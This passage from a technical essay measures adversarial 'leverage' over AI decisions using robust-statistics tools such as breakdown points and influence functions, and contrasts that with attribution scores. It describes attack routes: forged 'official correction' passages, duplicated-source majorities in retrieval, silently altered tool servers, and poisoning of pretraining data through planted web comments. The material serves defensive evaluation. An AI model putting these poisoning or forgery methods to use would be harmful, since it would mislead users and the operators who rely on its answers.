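# Measuring how far an adversary can move an AI system's decisions

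## How much a decision depends on an input, and how far an attacker can move it

AI systems base many of their answers and actions on material that other people wrote, such as web pages, company files, the output of outside software, and the model's training text. There are two ways to measure how a piece of that material affects a decision. One is to remove it and see whether the decision changes. The other is to assume that an attacker controls it and work out how far they could move the decision by rewriting it. Machine learning researchers have built many tools for the first, known as attribution. Statisticians have studied the second since the 1960s, for estimators such as the mean and the median.

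How much a decision depends on an input can differ greatly from how far an attacker can move it. In an invented example, two question-answering systems receive the same question and the same five passages, all of which support the answer that a certain bridge opened in 1932. System M returns the answer that most passages support. System O does the same unless a passage is labeled "official correction", in which case it returns whatever that passage supports. None of the five passages has this label.

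Removing any one passage leaves four that agree, so both systems still answer 1932. Removing two, three or four doesn't change the answer either. M and O give identical output on every selection from the original passages, because none of these selections triggers the exception in O. An attribution score is a number given to each input for its share in a decision. Any attribution score calculated from removals must therefore be the same for M and O.

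An attacker who replaces passages with forgeries that support 1952 needs three of them to change M's answer, since one leaves the vote at four to one and two leave it at three to two. Changing O's answer takes only one forgery, provided it has the right label.

| Change to the five passages | Answer of M | Answer of O |
|---|---|---|
| Remove any one | 1932 | 1932 |
| Replace one | 1932 | 1952 |
| Replace two | 1932 | 1952 |
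| Replace three | 1952 | 1952 |

*Dependence* is the change in a decision when someone removes, masks or slightly alters an input that is actually present. *Leverage* is the largest change in a stated decision that an attacker with a stated budget can cause (regression analysis has a "leverage score" too, which is a different quantity). The *budget* is what the attacker may change, counted in passages, tools, training examples or a fraction of them. In symbols, let f(x) be the decision on the inputs x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and let d be 0 when two decisions agree and 1 when they differ. Then

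- dependence on input i: Dᵢ = d( f(x), f(x without xᵢ) )
- leverage at budget k: Lₖ = the maximum of d( f(x), f(x′) ) over every x′ that differs from x in at most k inputs

In the example, Dᵢ is 0 for every passage in both systems. L₁ is 0 for M and 1 for O, and Lₖ for M reaches 1 only at k = 3. Leverage is harder to measure than dependence. Dependence compares the actual decision with one known alternative, which takes one extra run per passage. Leverage covers every text the attacker could write, so failing to find one that changes the decision doesn't prove that none exists.

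A leverage of 1 means that a successful forgery exists, but attackers may not find it. Suppose a hundred attackers each get one forged passage in front of O, and twenty of them happen to include the label. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system gives the attacker's chosen output, would be 20% for O and zero for M. *Exploitability* is the success rate of attacks that were not used to compute a score. Attacks that were used are excluded because a score derived from a particular attack will appear to predict that same attack well.

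Real language models behave somewhat like O. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated the questions with a short note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of the eight, the note flipped between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been right; Gemini-3.1-Pro showed no increase in wrong answers. In the five open-weight models, wording the note as a hedged suggestion flipped the fewest answers and citing a verified source flipped the most, while a factual note in the same format, included as a control, flipped at most 2.9%. The note had only the model's memory to overcome, with no other passages contradicting it, so the result doesn't show whether one such note would outweigh four honest passages.

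*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) provides some evidence on that. The researchers gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or product, so the models could not answer from memory. Eleven models preferred government and newspaper sources to private persons and social media users. But when one government table was paired with two copies of a social media table, every model favored the social media claim. The shift averaged 34 percentage points in answer probability when the copies carried different user names, and 30 points when they carried the same name. When a single table carried both names, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still favored the government claim. So these models, like M, respond to a majority, but largely to a majority of copies rather than of sources. M's threshold of three passages is therefore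 weaker protection than it looks, because one author can write all three. The experiment used forced choices between two options and models that are no longer recent, and newer systems may weigh copies differently.

### Who can write to the inputs

The system in the example uses *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which may be wrong or out of date, so RAG adds a search step before the answer. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes two stages. Software first converts the question and every document in a collection into vectors, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and selects the k documents nearest to the question. The language model then receives the question, those documents and its instructions, and writes the answer. Who can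 write to the collection depends on where its documents come from. Staff may be able to write to a company's own files, as may any customer whose messages are stored there, while anyone who has a web page or can edit Wikipedia can write to the public web. The survey treats "insert-only" access as the realistic case, in which the attacker can add documents but cannot read or delete existing ones. Such an attacker has to write a passage that both ranks among the top k and sways the answer. With k fixed at five, a forgery that ranks high enough pushes out an honest passage, so "replace" is accurate in the example even if the attacker deletes nothing. If the system instead kept all five honest passages and appended the forgeries, the attacker would need six forgeries to outvote them in M, but still only one in O.

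An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop. Its output triggers an action in an outside program (a *tool*), such as a database query or a calendar booking, and the result goes back into the model's input for the next step. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Under this protocol, each tool has a name, a description and a schema for its inputs, and the model can choose which tool to call. The client software copies the tool descriptions into the model's input and carries out the calls the model selects (Kraishan, 2026, *Same Name, Different Server*). A tool's publisher therefore supplies text to the model both in the description, before the model chooses a tool, and in the result, after the call. When a tool fetches web pages or email, strangers can supply text too.

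Anyone can publish a server, the program that offers such tools, in the protocol's public registry. Kraishan counted 21,643 servers there in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed what they advertise between versions, and 40.6% had done so without changing any identifier. Among the servers that changed, 370 (4.2% of the 8,900) had kept the same name but redirected their address to a different host. The registry holds no tool definitions, so Kraishan could not check whether the tools' own descriptions had changed. The protocol directs client software to treat a tool's annotations, the fields that describe its behaviour, as untrusted unless the server is trusted. People other than the publishers may also be able to interfere, since *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 91.8% of 414 internet-facing servers lacked authentication through OAuth, a common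 standard for controlling access.

*Training-data poisoning* happens earlier, so no forged passage needs to be present when the user asks a question. A language model learns its behaviour from a very large body of text, and an attacker who slips examples into that text can change what the finished model does. The change can affect chosen questions, or it can appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, which is called a backdoor. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out in its taxonomy of attacks that developers scrape training text from many sources, and that an attacker may be able to buy web domains on a published list of training pages and change their content. Outsiders can also influence later stages of training if developers collect example answers or ratings from large numbers of people.

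An attacker may not need their own website to poison training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a web archive that many training sets draw on, and found public comments on 3.4% of them. They then simulated planting comments on those pages. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the quality filters, so about 0.13% of all pages would carry a planted comment through both steps. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The 0.13% assumes that the attacker can post on every page with comments, so it is closer to an upper limit for this route than to a forecast. Some people are already trying to reach training data by other routes. *Anti-AI in the Wild*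 (2026) examines Poison Fountain, a service dating from December 2025 that publishes poisoned text for web crawlers to collect.

### What each measure is good for

Measuring dependence helps explain a decision that has already been made. A user can check which passage an answer rests on, and a developer can look for the mislabelled training examples behind an error. Investigators can also use it after an attack. Suppose O has just answered 1952. Removing the forged passage changes the answer back to 1932 and removing any other passage changes nothing, so the test that gave five zeros before the attack now identifies the forgery. M is harder to investigate because, with three forgeries in place, removing one leaves a two-two tie, and the investigator has to try removing passages in groups. Tran and colleagues describe a family of tools that do this kind of tracing in RAG systems, and call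 them "largely diagnostic rather than preventive". NIST describes the counterpart for training data, called poison forensics, which starts once someone has detected an attack and works back to the responsible examples.

A dependence score for one kind of change may also not apply to another. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, trained a simple classifier on small images of clothing, where they could compute each training example's effect exactly. Ranking the examples by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them extra weight, even though both sets of effects were exact. An attacker who substitutes a new example makes yet another kind of change, and there is no reason to expect either ranking to predict its effect.

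Leverage is useful for decisions that have to be made before anything has gone wrong. An operator deciding whether to let O search the public web needs to know that one passage can flip its decision, and that the label causes the flip. The operator can then check who issued a correction, or strip the label from pages outside a trusted list. For M, it would make more sense to limit how many passages can come from one author. An operator couldn't identify either step from the dependence scores, which are identical in the two systems. The owner of an agent faces similar choices about which servers to connect and which calls need a person's approval. Given Kraishan's figures on silent changes, a tool the owner has inspected may also be different by the next month.

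High leverage can be useful. O's exception helps as long as the corrections are genuine, and a system would gain nothing from retrieval if no passage could change its decisions. Kumar and Chopra make a similar point about deference to sources, and propose that evaluators measure both how well a system rejects false claims and how well it uses correct evidence.

The uses of the two measures also overlap, since measuring dependence can help defend against an attack in progress. Tran and colleagues also describe filters that drop passages with an abnormally large effect on the answer. In the example, such a filter would have a good chance against the single forgery in O, but a worse chance against the three in M, where no passage stands out.

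In the example, M and O were constructed so that dependence and leverage would differ, but the two may coincide in real systems. If the sources a system routinely relies on are also the ones through which an attacker can move its decisions furthest, dependence scores, which are easier to compute, could be used in place of leverage. Estimates of leverage can also be wrong, because the search used to produce them can miss a forgery that a real attacker would find, or find one that no attacker would think of. An operator with a limited testing budget therefore needs to know which measures predict exploitability, meaning that higher scores go with more frequent success by attacks that played no part in producing the score.

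## Influence function, gross-error sensitivity and breakdown point

An estimator is a rule that turns a sample of numbers into a single number, as the mean and the median do. Robust statistics studies how far that number can move when part of the sample is wrong. The field dates from Peter Huber's 1964 paper on estimating the center of a distribution. *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (Hampel, 1992) credits that paper with the first general mathematical definitions of what it means for a statistical model to be approximately valid. *Short course on robust statistics* (Loh, 2025) writes Huber's model as (1 − ε)F + εH, where most of the data come from the expected distribution F, but a share ε comes from some other distribution H, which could be anything. The model doesn't require an attacker, but it covers one who controls a share ε of the data, and the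 worst possible H is that attacker's best attack.

Frank Hampel introduced the influence function and the breakdown point in his 1968 thesis and developed them in papers of 1971 and 1974. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, explains why he wanted both. He approximated estimators by straight lines, as engineers had long done with complicated functions, but he also needed to know how far from the starting point the line would stay useful. The simplest answer was the distance to the nearest pole, where the estimate becomes infinite. His definitions apply to whole distributions. In 1983 David Donoho and Huber published a finite-sample version of the breakdown point, which counts corrupted values one at a time and is therefore the easiest to apply to a small set, such as five passages.

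### Counting corrupted values

The sample 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 has a mean of 4 and a median of 4. Removing any one value moves either of them by at most 0.5, so a removal test gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Replacing 6 with 1000 raises the mean to 1014/5 = 202.8 but leaves the median at 4. An attacker can move the median by replacing low values instead. Changing 2 to 1000 raises the median to 5, and changing 3 to 1000 as well raises it to 6. Changing a third value to 1000 raises the median to 1000.

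The 20% trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest fifths of the values and averages the rest, which here are 3, 4 and 5. One outlier can move it by at most 1, because trimming discards the outlier. If two outliers are on the same side, trimming discards only one of them, so the sample 2, 3, 4, 1000, 1000 has a trimmed mean of about 336.

| Values replaced | Largest shift of the mean | Largest shift of the 20% trimmed mean | Largest shift of the median |
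|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | unlimited | unlimited | 2 |
| 3 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

For an estimator T and a sample X of n values, the columns of this table are values of

- b(k) = the supremum of |T(X′) − T(X)| over every X′ that differs from X in at most k values

(The supremum is the maximum, or the limit that the values approach if they never reach one.) This is leverage at budget k, with the distance d between two decisions now a difference between two numbers. Plotted against k, it is the finite-sample form of the *maximum-bias curve*. The *breakdown point* is the smallest budget at which the curve becomes infinite, expressed as a share of the data. It has two versions, depending on whether the attacker replaces values or adds them:

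- under replacement: (1/n) · min{ k : b(k) = ∞ }
- under addition: min{ k/(n + k) : the supremum of |T(X with Y added) − T(X)| is ∞ }, where Y is any set of k new values

For the mean of five values, the breakdown point is 1/5 if the attacker replaces values and 1/6 if the attacker adds them. For the median, Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give the replacement figure as (n + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n, which is 3/5 here. Under addition, the attacker needs five new values, so the figure is 5/10. With four large values added, the median is still 6, the largest original value, but with five it is the average of 6 and a number the attacker chose. As the sample grows, both versions converge to 0 for the mean and 1/2 for the median. For a trimmed mean that drops a share α of the values from each end, the limit is α. Some authors, including Loh, report the largest share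 that an estimator can withstand instead of the smallest that breaks it, so their figure for the median of five values is 2/5.

### The effect of a very small share

The influence function describes what happens at the other end of the scale, when the corrupted share is close to zero. Let Δₓ be a distribution with all its mass at the point x. Mixing a share t of Δₓ into F moves the estimate, and the influence function is the rate of that movement as t shrinks:

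- IF(x; T, F) = the limit, as t → 0, of [ T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F) ] / t

The *gross-error sensitivity* γ* is the supremum of |IF(x; T, F)| over all x. The influence function describes the effect of one data point x, and γ* gives the worst case when an attacker chooses x.

If F has mean μ, the mixture has mean (1 − t)μ + tx. Subtracting μ and dividing by t leaves x − μ. The influence function of the mean is therefore a straight line with no upper limit, so γ* is infinite.

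For the median, suppose that x lies above the median m of F. The new median m(t) is the point with half of the mixture below it. None of the added mass is below it, so

(1 − t) · F(m(t)) = 1/2, which gives F(m(t)) = 1 / (2(1 − t))

Differentiating both sides at t = 0 gives f(m) · m′(0) = 1/2, where f is the density of F. So the median moves at the rate 1/(2f(m)), and by symmetry it moves at the same rate in the other direction when x lies below m. The distance of x from the median makes no difference. The standard normal distribution has density 1/√(2π), about 0.399, at its median, so

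γ* = √(2π)/2 = √(π/2) ≈ 1.253

Corrupting 1% of the data can therefore move the median by about 0.0125 standard deviations.

The trimmed mean falls between the mean and the median. A corrupted value near the center shifts it as it would shift an ordinary mean. A distant one is dropped in place of a value near the cut-off, which then stays in the average. If F is symmetric around zero and a share α of it lies above the cut-off q, the influence function is x/(1 − 2α) between −q and q, and ±q/(1 − 2α) outside that range. With 10% trimmed from each end of a standard normal, q is 1.282 and γ* is 1.282/0.8, or about 1.60. This is 28% higher than the median's γ*, and the median's breakdown point is five times that of the trimmed mean.

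### Where the local forecast fails

The gross-error sensitivity gives a quick forecast of the damage from a larger attack, namely γ* times the corrupted share. The true figure is the maximum-bias curve, which for whole distributions is

B(ε) = the supremum of |T((1 − ε)F + εH) − T(F)| over every H

For the median, the equation used to find the influence function also gives the exact curve. A corrupted value counts only as being above or below the median, so the attacker can do no better than to put the whole share ε far out on one side. The median then moves to the b that solves (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and so

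B(ε) = Φ⁻¹( 1 / (2(1 − ε)) )

At 10% contamination this is Φ⁻¹(0.5556) = 0.140, and the forecast is 1.253 × 0.1 = 0.125. At 40% it is Φ⁻¹(0.8333) = 0.967, and the forecast is 1.253 × 0.4 = 0.501.

| Share corrupted | Worst bias of the median | Linear forecast | Forecast ÷ worst bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.140 | 0.125 | 90% |
| 12.5% | 0.180 | 0.157 | 87% |
| 25% | 0.431 | 0.313 | 73% |
| 40% | 0.967 | 0.501 | 52% |
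| 49% | 2.062 | 0.614 | 30% |
| 50% | unlimited | 0.627 | – |

Hampel's rule of thumb is that linear forecasts are very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. For the median these points are 12.5% and 25%, where the forecast is too low by 13% and 27%. That may be good enough for comparing estimators, but anyone using the forecast as a safety margin would underestimate how far an adversary can move the median. Loh proves that, against this kind of attack, the median has the smallest worst-case bias of all estimators that move along with the data when every value shifts by the same amount.

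Two estimators can have the same influence function and very different breakdown points, so measuring the effect of very small shares of corrupted data, however precisely, can't reveal this difference. Huber's estimator is the number T at which the deviations xᵢ − T add up to zero after each has been clipped to lie between −c and c. At the standard normal, its influence function is x/(2Φ(c) − 1) for x between −c and c, and is constant beyond ±c. Setting c to 1.282 gives exactly the influence function of the 10% trimmed mean, with the same γ* of 1.60. But *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (Huber, 1984) shows that estimators of this clipped type have a breakdown point of 1/2, compared with 1/10 for the trimmed mean. An attacker who controls 15% of the data can therefore move Huber's estimator by at most about 0.285, but can move the trimmed mean by any amount.

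The contaminated share is also not always small. An attacker who replaces one of five retrieved passages changes 20% of them, and at that share the influence function's estimate of the shift in the median is about a fifth too low. The share can be much smaller in training data, where a forged example may be one among millions.

### Yes-or-no decisions

An AI system that approves or refuses a payment cannot make an infinite error, so the natural replacement for the breakdown point is the smallest budget that can flip the decision. In the notation of the first section, this is the smallest k for which Lₖ = 1. As a share of the passages, it is 3/5 under replacement and 6/11 under addition for M, which follows the majority, and 1/5 under replacement and 1/6 under addition for O, which obeys any "official correction".

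The influence function of a yes-or-no output is usually either zero or infinite. When M and O each have a very large number of passages, all in agreement, a small share of forgeries never changes M's answer. M's influence function is therefore zero everywhere, and so is its gross-error sensitivity, although a majority of forgeries would still flip the answer. In O, a forgery with the label changes the answer however small its share t. The change is 1, so the ratio of change to share, 1/t, grows without limit as t shrinks, and the gross-error sensitivity is infinite. Gross-error sensitivity therefore separates the two systems, which no removal-based score could do, but only because the supremum is taken over every text the attacker might write, including those with the label. An estimate that used only ordinary passages would give zero for both.

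The local measure is more informative when applied to the number behind the decision, such as the probability that a model gives to "approve", or a score for each document. Suppose a system scores five documents for and against paying an invoice and approves the payment if the average is above zero. All five are honest and score +1. Replacing one with a forgery that scores below −4 turns the average negative. If the system clips scores to between −3 and 3, as in Huber's estimator, each forgery can lower the average by at most 4/5 = 0.8. The margin is 1, so the attacker needs more than 1/0.8 = 1.25 forgeries, which means two. With the median instead of the average, the attacker would need three. Dividing the margin by the largest effect of one input gives the exact budget for the clipped average because the effects add up, but it doesn't work when one passage changes how the system reads the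 others.

The apparent strength of an attack also depends on whether it is measured in probabilities or logits. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and can be any number, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. An attack that lowers the probability of approval from 0.60 to 0.40 changes the probability by 0.20 and the logit by 0.81. An attack that raises it from 0.99 to 0.999 changes the probability by only 0.009 but the logit by 2.31. The second attack looks almost three times as powerful in logits, but only the first changes the decision if the threshold is 0.5. An evaluator who reports gross-error sensitivity for a model's logits should therefore also report the distance to the decision threshold.

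### What counts as breakdown

In *Breakdown and groups*, Davies and Gather (2005) argued that the breakdown point had succeeded only for problems with a certain symmetry, and that definitions for other problems had left the symmetry out. For the center of a distribution, the symmetry is translation equivariance, which means that adding a constant c to every value adds c to the estimate.

Translation equivariance limits the breakdown point to 1/2. Adding c to half of the values in an even-sized sample gives a new sample, A. Subtracting c from every value in A gives a second sample, B, in which the half that had moved is back where it started and the other half has moved by −c. A and B each differ from the original sample in half of the values. Their estimates differ by exactly c because the estimator is translation-equivariant, so at least one of them is c/2 or more away from the original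 estimate. Since an attacker can make c as large as they like, corrupting half of the data breaks every translation-equivariant estimator.

Without the symmetry there is no such limit. Davies and Gather clipped an ordinary least-squares slope to lie between −n and n, where n is the sample size. The clipped slope still converges to the right answer as the sample grows, but it can never be infinite, so its breakdown point is 1. The mean can be clipped in the same way. The mean of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1000 is 202.8, which becomes 5 when clipped to lie between −5 and 5. By the definition this estimator never breaks down, even though one corrupted value has pushed it to the end of its range. An estimator that ignores the data and always returns 4 also has a breakdown point of 1. Davies and Gather wrote that they knew of no case where anyone had shown, without using this kind of symmetry, that the best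 possible breakdown point for reasonable estimators is less than 1.

The objection applies to AI systems that output probabilities. A probability always lies between 0 and 1, so the definition, taken literally, would give every such system a breakdown point of 1.

In one of six replies that the journal printed under the shared title *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Hampel (2005) pointed out that his definition had never mentioned symmetry, and that he had been thinking of correlations, which have no symmetry of this kind. He conceded that such breakdown points had not become popular. He thought that clipping an estimator to improve its breakdown point violates the spirit of the concept, which is the smallest share of contamination that makes a procedure totally uninformative or unusable. His example for classification was a rule that has become no better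 than a random guess. This standard applies to a whole system, and it is much harder for an attacker to reach than flipping a single decision. O can give a wrong answer to one question after one forgery and remain accurate on every other question.

Tyler (2005) suggested counting an estimator as broken when an attacker can push it to the boundary of its possible values. This definition handles both the clipped mean and the constant. But an attack can also ruin an estimate by pushing it to the middle of its range. Genton and Lucas (2005) give the example of a time series where each value is θ times the previous one plus noise, with θ between −1 and 1. Large outliers drive the least-squares estimate of θ toward zero. With noise of standard deviation 1, a true θ of 0.8 and outliers of size 10 at 5% of the time points, their formula gives an estimate of 0.29. With outliers of size 100, it gives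 0.004. Zero is an ordinary value for θ, but the estimate is useless because it would be close to zero whatever the true θ was.

Genton and Lucas therefore define breakdown as a loss of information about the clean data. Their definition, first published in 2003 and revised in this reply, considers the set of values that the estimator gives across all possible clean samples once the outliers are present. The estimator has broken down when that set shrinks to isolated points. By this standard, the clipped slope breaks down with one outlier, since a large enough outlier sets it to n or −n for every clean sample. The definition also separates methods that are equal under the usual one. Two robust regression methods, least median of squares and deepest regression, both have a breakdown point of 50% in simple regression, but in the time series the figure is 22.1% for least median of squares and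 50% for deepest regression.

Davies and Gather disputed the revised definition in their *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005). They added a tiny wave to the clipped slope, so that its value still varied slightly with the clean data, and its breakdown point under that definition went back up to 1. They also noted that computers store numbers with limited digits, so every estimator run on a computer has finitely many possible values and would count as broken before an attack begins. They further objected that the definition ignores the size of the error. In their example, the law requires a German insurer to assume a male life expectancy of 75. This figure carries no information about the insurer's data but does little harm, whereas 65 would be ruinous.

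A yes-or-no decision has only two possible values, and Genton and Lucas acknowledge that their definition needs a different measure when the number of possible values is finite. Oja's (2005) definition needs no such change. Under it, an estimator breaks down when the set of all values that an attacker can produce with s outliers no longer depends on the clean data. For the median of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, the set is the number 4 with no outliers, the range from 3 to 5 with one, the range from 2 to 6 with two, and every number with three. For a decision, the set starts as {yes} or {no} and becomes {yes, no} once the budget is large enough to flip it. Oja's definition therefore gives the usual breakdown point for the median and the smallest flipping budget for a decision, without requiring infinite errors.

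Decisions also have a symmetry that can replace translation. Suppose a system treats two answers alike, so that swapping them in every passage swaps its decision. Suppose it receives five honest passages, all with the answer yes. One attack changes three of them to no, and another changes only the other two. Swapping yes and no turns one resulting set of passages into the other, so the system must give opposite decisions on the two sets, and one of those decisions must be no. An attacker therefore never needs more than three forgeries out of five, or just over half in general, to flip such a system's decision. M reaches this limit, so no system that treats the answers alike can do better when all the honest passages agree.

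A system that treats the answers differently can exceed the limit in one direction, but it becomes easier to move in the other. If it approves a payment only when all five documents support it, an attacker needs five forgeries to turn a unanimous refusal into an approval, but only one to turn a unanimous approval into a refusal. This may be a good trade-off for a bank. A single breakdown point would not show the difference, so the flipping budget should be reported separately for each direction.

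Davies and Gather also questioned the proof of the 1/2 limit. The proof makes the corrupted half of the data an exact copy of what the honest half might have been. For example, if a sample contains 1.5, 1.8, 1.3 and the same three numbers each increased by a large λ, no translation-equivariant estimator can identify the honest set. If one number in the second set is off by 0.01, an estimator built to look for the original pattern can identify it. The median breaks down in both cases, so the symmetry between the two sets doesn't by itself explain the median's behaviour. Rousseeuw (2005) found this objection unconvincing, because breakdown is a worst-case concept and one bad sample is enough. His argument is the stronger one when the attacker is deliberate, since an attacker can copy the style and format of honest passages exactly.

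Tyler's reply explains why it matters that the attack is deliberate. Some estimators follow the densest cluster in the data, so they break down only if the corrupted values form a tight cluster of their own. Scattered errors may leave them unharmed even when most of the data is bad. M has the same property. Three forgeries that all name 1952 change its answer, but if they name three different years, the two honest passages for 1932 are still the largest group. A test that corrupts passages at random would therefore overestimate the number of forgeries a coordinated attacker needs.

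A low flipping budget doesn't always mean a system is bad. In their rejoinder, Davies and Gather moved the values of a 20-point sample one at a time. The median stayed near zero for nine moves and jumped to about 100 at the tenth, which they thought deserved to be called "breakdown". They had already done the same with a rank correlation, a measure of how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It went from −0.332 to 1 over 14 moves, but each step was small and each value was reasonable for the data at that stage, so they saw no breakdown. A yes-or-no output always jumps when it flips, even if the evidence behind it has barely changed. If the honest passages are split three to two, one forgery flips M. This is not a fault in M, because one more honest passage on the other side should have the same effect.

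The budget therefore depends on both the system and the particular set of inputs. Davies and Gather's 2007 paper gives an example of the same dependence in statistics, using the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread defined as the median distance of the values from their own median. In a sample of 11 different values, five must be replaced to break the measure. But if five of the 11 values are 1.3 and the median is also 1.3, changing one more value to 1.3 reduces the measured spread from 0.2 to zero, which statisticians count as breakdown. For an AI system, an evaluator would need to find the flipping budget for many questions and report how it varies, including the share of questions where a single forged passage is enough.

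## What attribution scores measure and why they can miss leverage

Attribution scores compare the actual decision with a limited set of alternatives, and the main methods differ in which alternatives they use.

### How the scores are computed

The simplest score is the effect of removing one part of the input. For language models, researchers usually measure the change in the probability of the original response, since a model can become less sure of an answer without changing it. This requires one run per part, which takes a lot of compute when the parts are single tokens (words or pieces of words). *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the compute by using a smaller model to discard most of the parts first. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives a method in which the number of runs for long prompts depends on the accuracy required but not on the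 prompt's length. The method assumes that interactions among many parts have only small effects, and the paper's measurements on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, were consistent with this.

Removing one input shows nothing when the others are enough to support the answer, as in systems M and O. *Shapley values*, which come from a 1953 method for dividing the winnings of a game among its players, deal with this by adding the inputs one at a time and averaging over every possible order. The score of input i is

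- φᵢ = the sum, over every set S that doesn't contain i, of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the value function v(S) is the system's output when only the inputs in S are known. Suppose that M and O give no answer without any passages, and that v is 1 when the answer is 1932 and 0 otherwise. The first passage to arrive then gets all the credit, and since each of the five is first in a fifth of the orders, each scores 1/5.

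Unlike a passage of text, an income figure can't be left out, because a loan model needs one to run. SHAP, the usual form of Shapley values in machine learning, therefore averages the model's output over the values that missing features could take. These can include values an attacker might choose, but they affect the score only through the average.

A *gradient* is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes, ∂f/∂xᵢ, so it compares the actual input with others a tiny distance away. *Integrated gradients* also use a baseline b, such as an all-black image. They average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, and multiply by the distance:

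- IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf( b + α(x − b) ) dα

For passages, a common approach is to fit a simple equation to the results of many random removals. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) splits the context into sentences and keeps or drops each one at random. For each selection, it computes the logit of the probability the model assigns to its original response. It then fits a linear equation with one weight per sentence, and these weights are the scores. Since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, the fitting method favors equations in which most weights are zero, which keeps the number of runs low. In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences.

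Cohen-Wang and colleagues test attribution scores in two ways. The first test removes the highest-scoring sentences and measures how far the probability of the response falls. The second checks whether the scores correctly rank the effects of random removals. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the second test to defend linear equations of this kind, which researchers have also fitted to training examples, input features and the internal parts of models. A score that does well on both tests is good at predicting the effect of removing sentences, but neither test measures the effect of rewriting one.

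Training examples need a different method, because removing one means training the model again. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining. Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimize the average loss over n training examples, and let L(z, θ) be the loss on an example z. Giving z a small extra weight ε changes the minimum to θ(ε), where the gradient of the total loss is again zero:

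∇R(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0, where R is the average loss

Differentiating at ε = 0 gives Hθ′(0) + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. The influence of z on the parameters is therefore

- I(z) = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing z is the same as giving it an extra weight of −1/n, so the parameters should change by about −I(z)/n. Koh and Liang tested this on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, using the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test image. The estimates closely matched the results of removing each image and retraining.

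The classical formula requires an invertible Hessian, which deep networks generally don't have. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu et al., 2026) avoids the inverse by sampling many slightly altered versions of the trained network. The score is minus the covariance, across these versions, between the loss on the training example and the output of interest. This method predicts the results of retraining about as well as the best versions of the classical formula and, like them, scores the examples in the training set.

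| Score | Alternatives to the actual input | Content that was not there |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The input with one part missing | None |
| Shapley value, with parts left out | Every selection of the actual parts | None |
| SHAP | Every selection, with other values for the missing features | Included in an average |
| Gradient | Inputs a tiny distance away | Tiny changes only |
| Integrated gradients | Inputs on the line to a baseline | Points on that line only |
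| ContextCite | Random selections of the actual sentences | None |
| Influence function for training data | Slightly more or less weight on an actual example | None |

### The common root in Hampel's influence function

Koh and Liang's formula is Hampel's influence function, applied to a model's parameters instead of a mean or a median. *Estimators from Convex Geometries of the Simplex* (2026) gives the same expression, −H⁻¹ times the gradient of the loss at x, for statistical estimators that minimize a loss. Data attribution evaluates the function at the n training examples, while gross-error sensitivity takes the worst case over every example an attacker could supply.

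The two can be as far apart as zero and infinity. Suppose the training data are the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and the model is a line through the origin, fitted by least squares. The slope is Σxy/Σx² = 28/14 = 2, and the influence of a point (x, y) on it is

- I(x, y) = x(y − 2x) / (14/3)

All three points lie exactly on the line, so y − 2x is zero and every training example has an influence of zero. But the influence of an example at x = 3 grows without limit as its y moves away from 6. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) describes how, in least squares generally, changing a single data point by enough can change the result by any amount. Replacing (3, 6) with (3, −30), for instance, changes the slope from 2 to (2 + 8 − 90)/14, or about −5.7.

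Another way to fit the slope is to take the median of the ratios y/x. This also gives 2, even after any one or two of the points are removed, so its removal scores are the same as those of least squares. But with the forged point, the ratios are 2, 2 and −10, and the median stays at 2.

*Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) gives a version of gross-error sensitivity that an evaluator can apply to a particular dataset. It is the largest change in the estimate that adding any single point to the n existing ones could cause, multiplied by n + 1. In the example, it is infinite for least squares and zero for the median of ratios, because a fourth ratio can't move the median of 2, 2 and 2.

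Koh and Liang's method can also estimate the effect of a point that isn't in the data. Replacing z with a new example z′ should change the parameters by about (I(z′) − I(z))/n. For the forged point above, the formula gives a change in slope of −7.71, which is exact because x stays the same. Koh and Liang used this to alter training images in ways that changed a network's predictions. The formula can therefore help measure dependence or leverage, depending on which points the evaluator puts into it.

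### Why removals cannot reveal leverage

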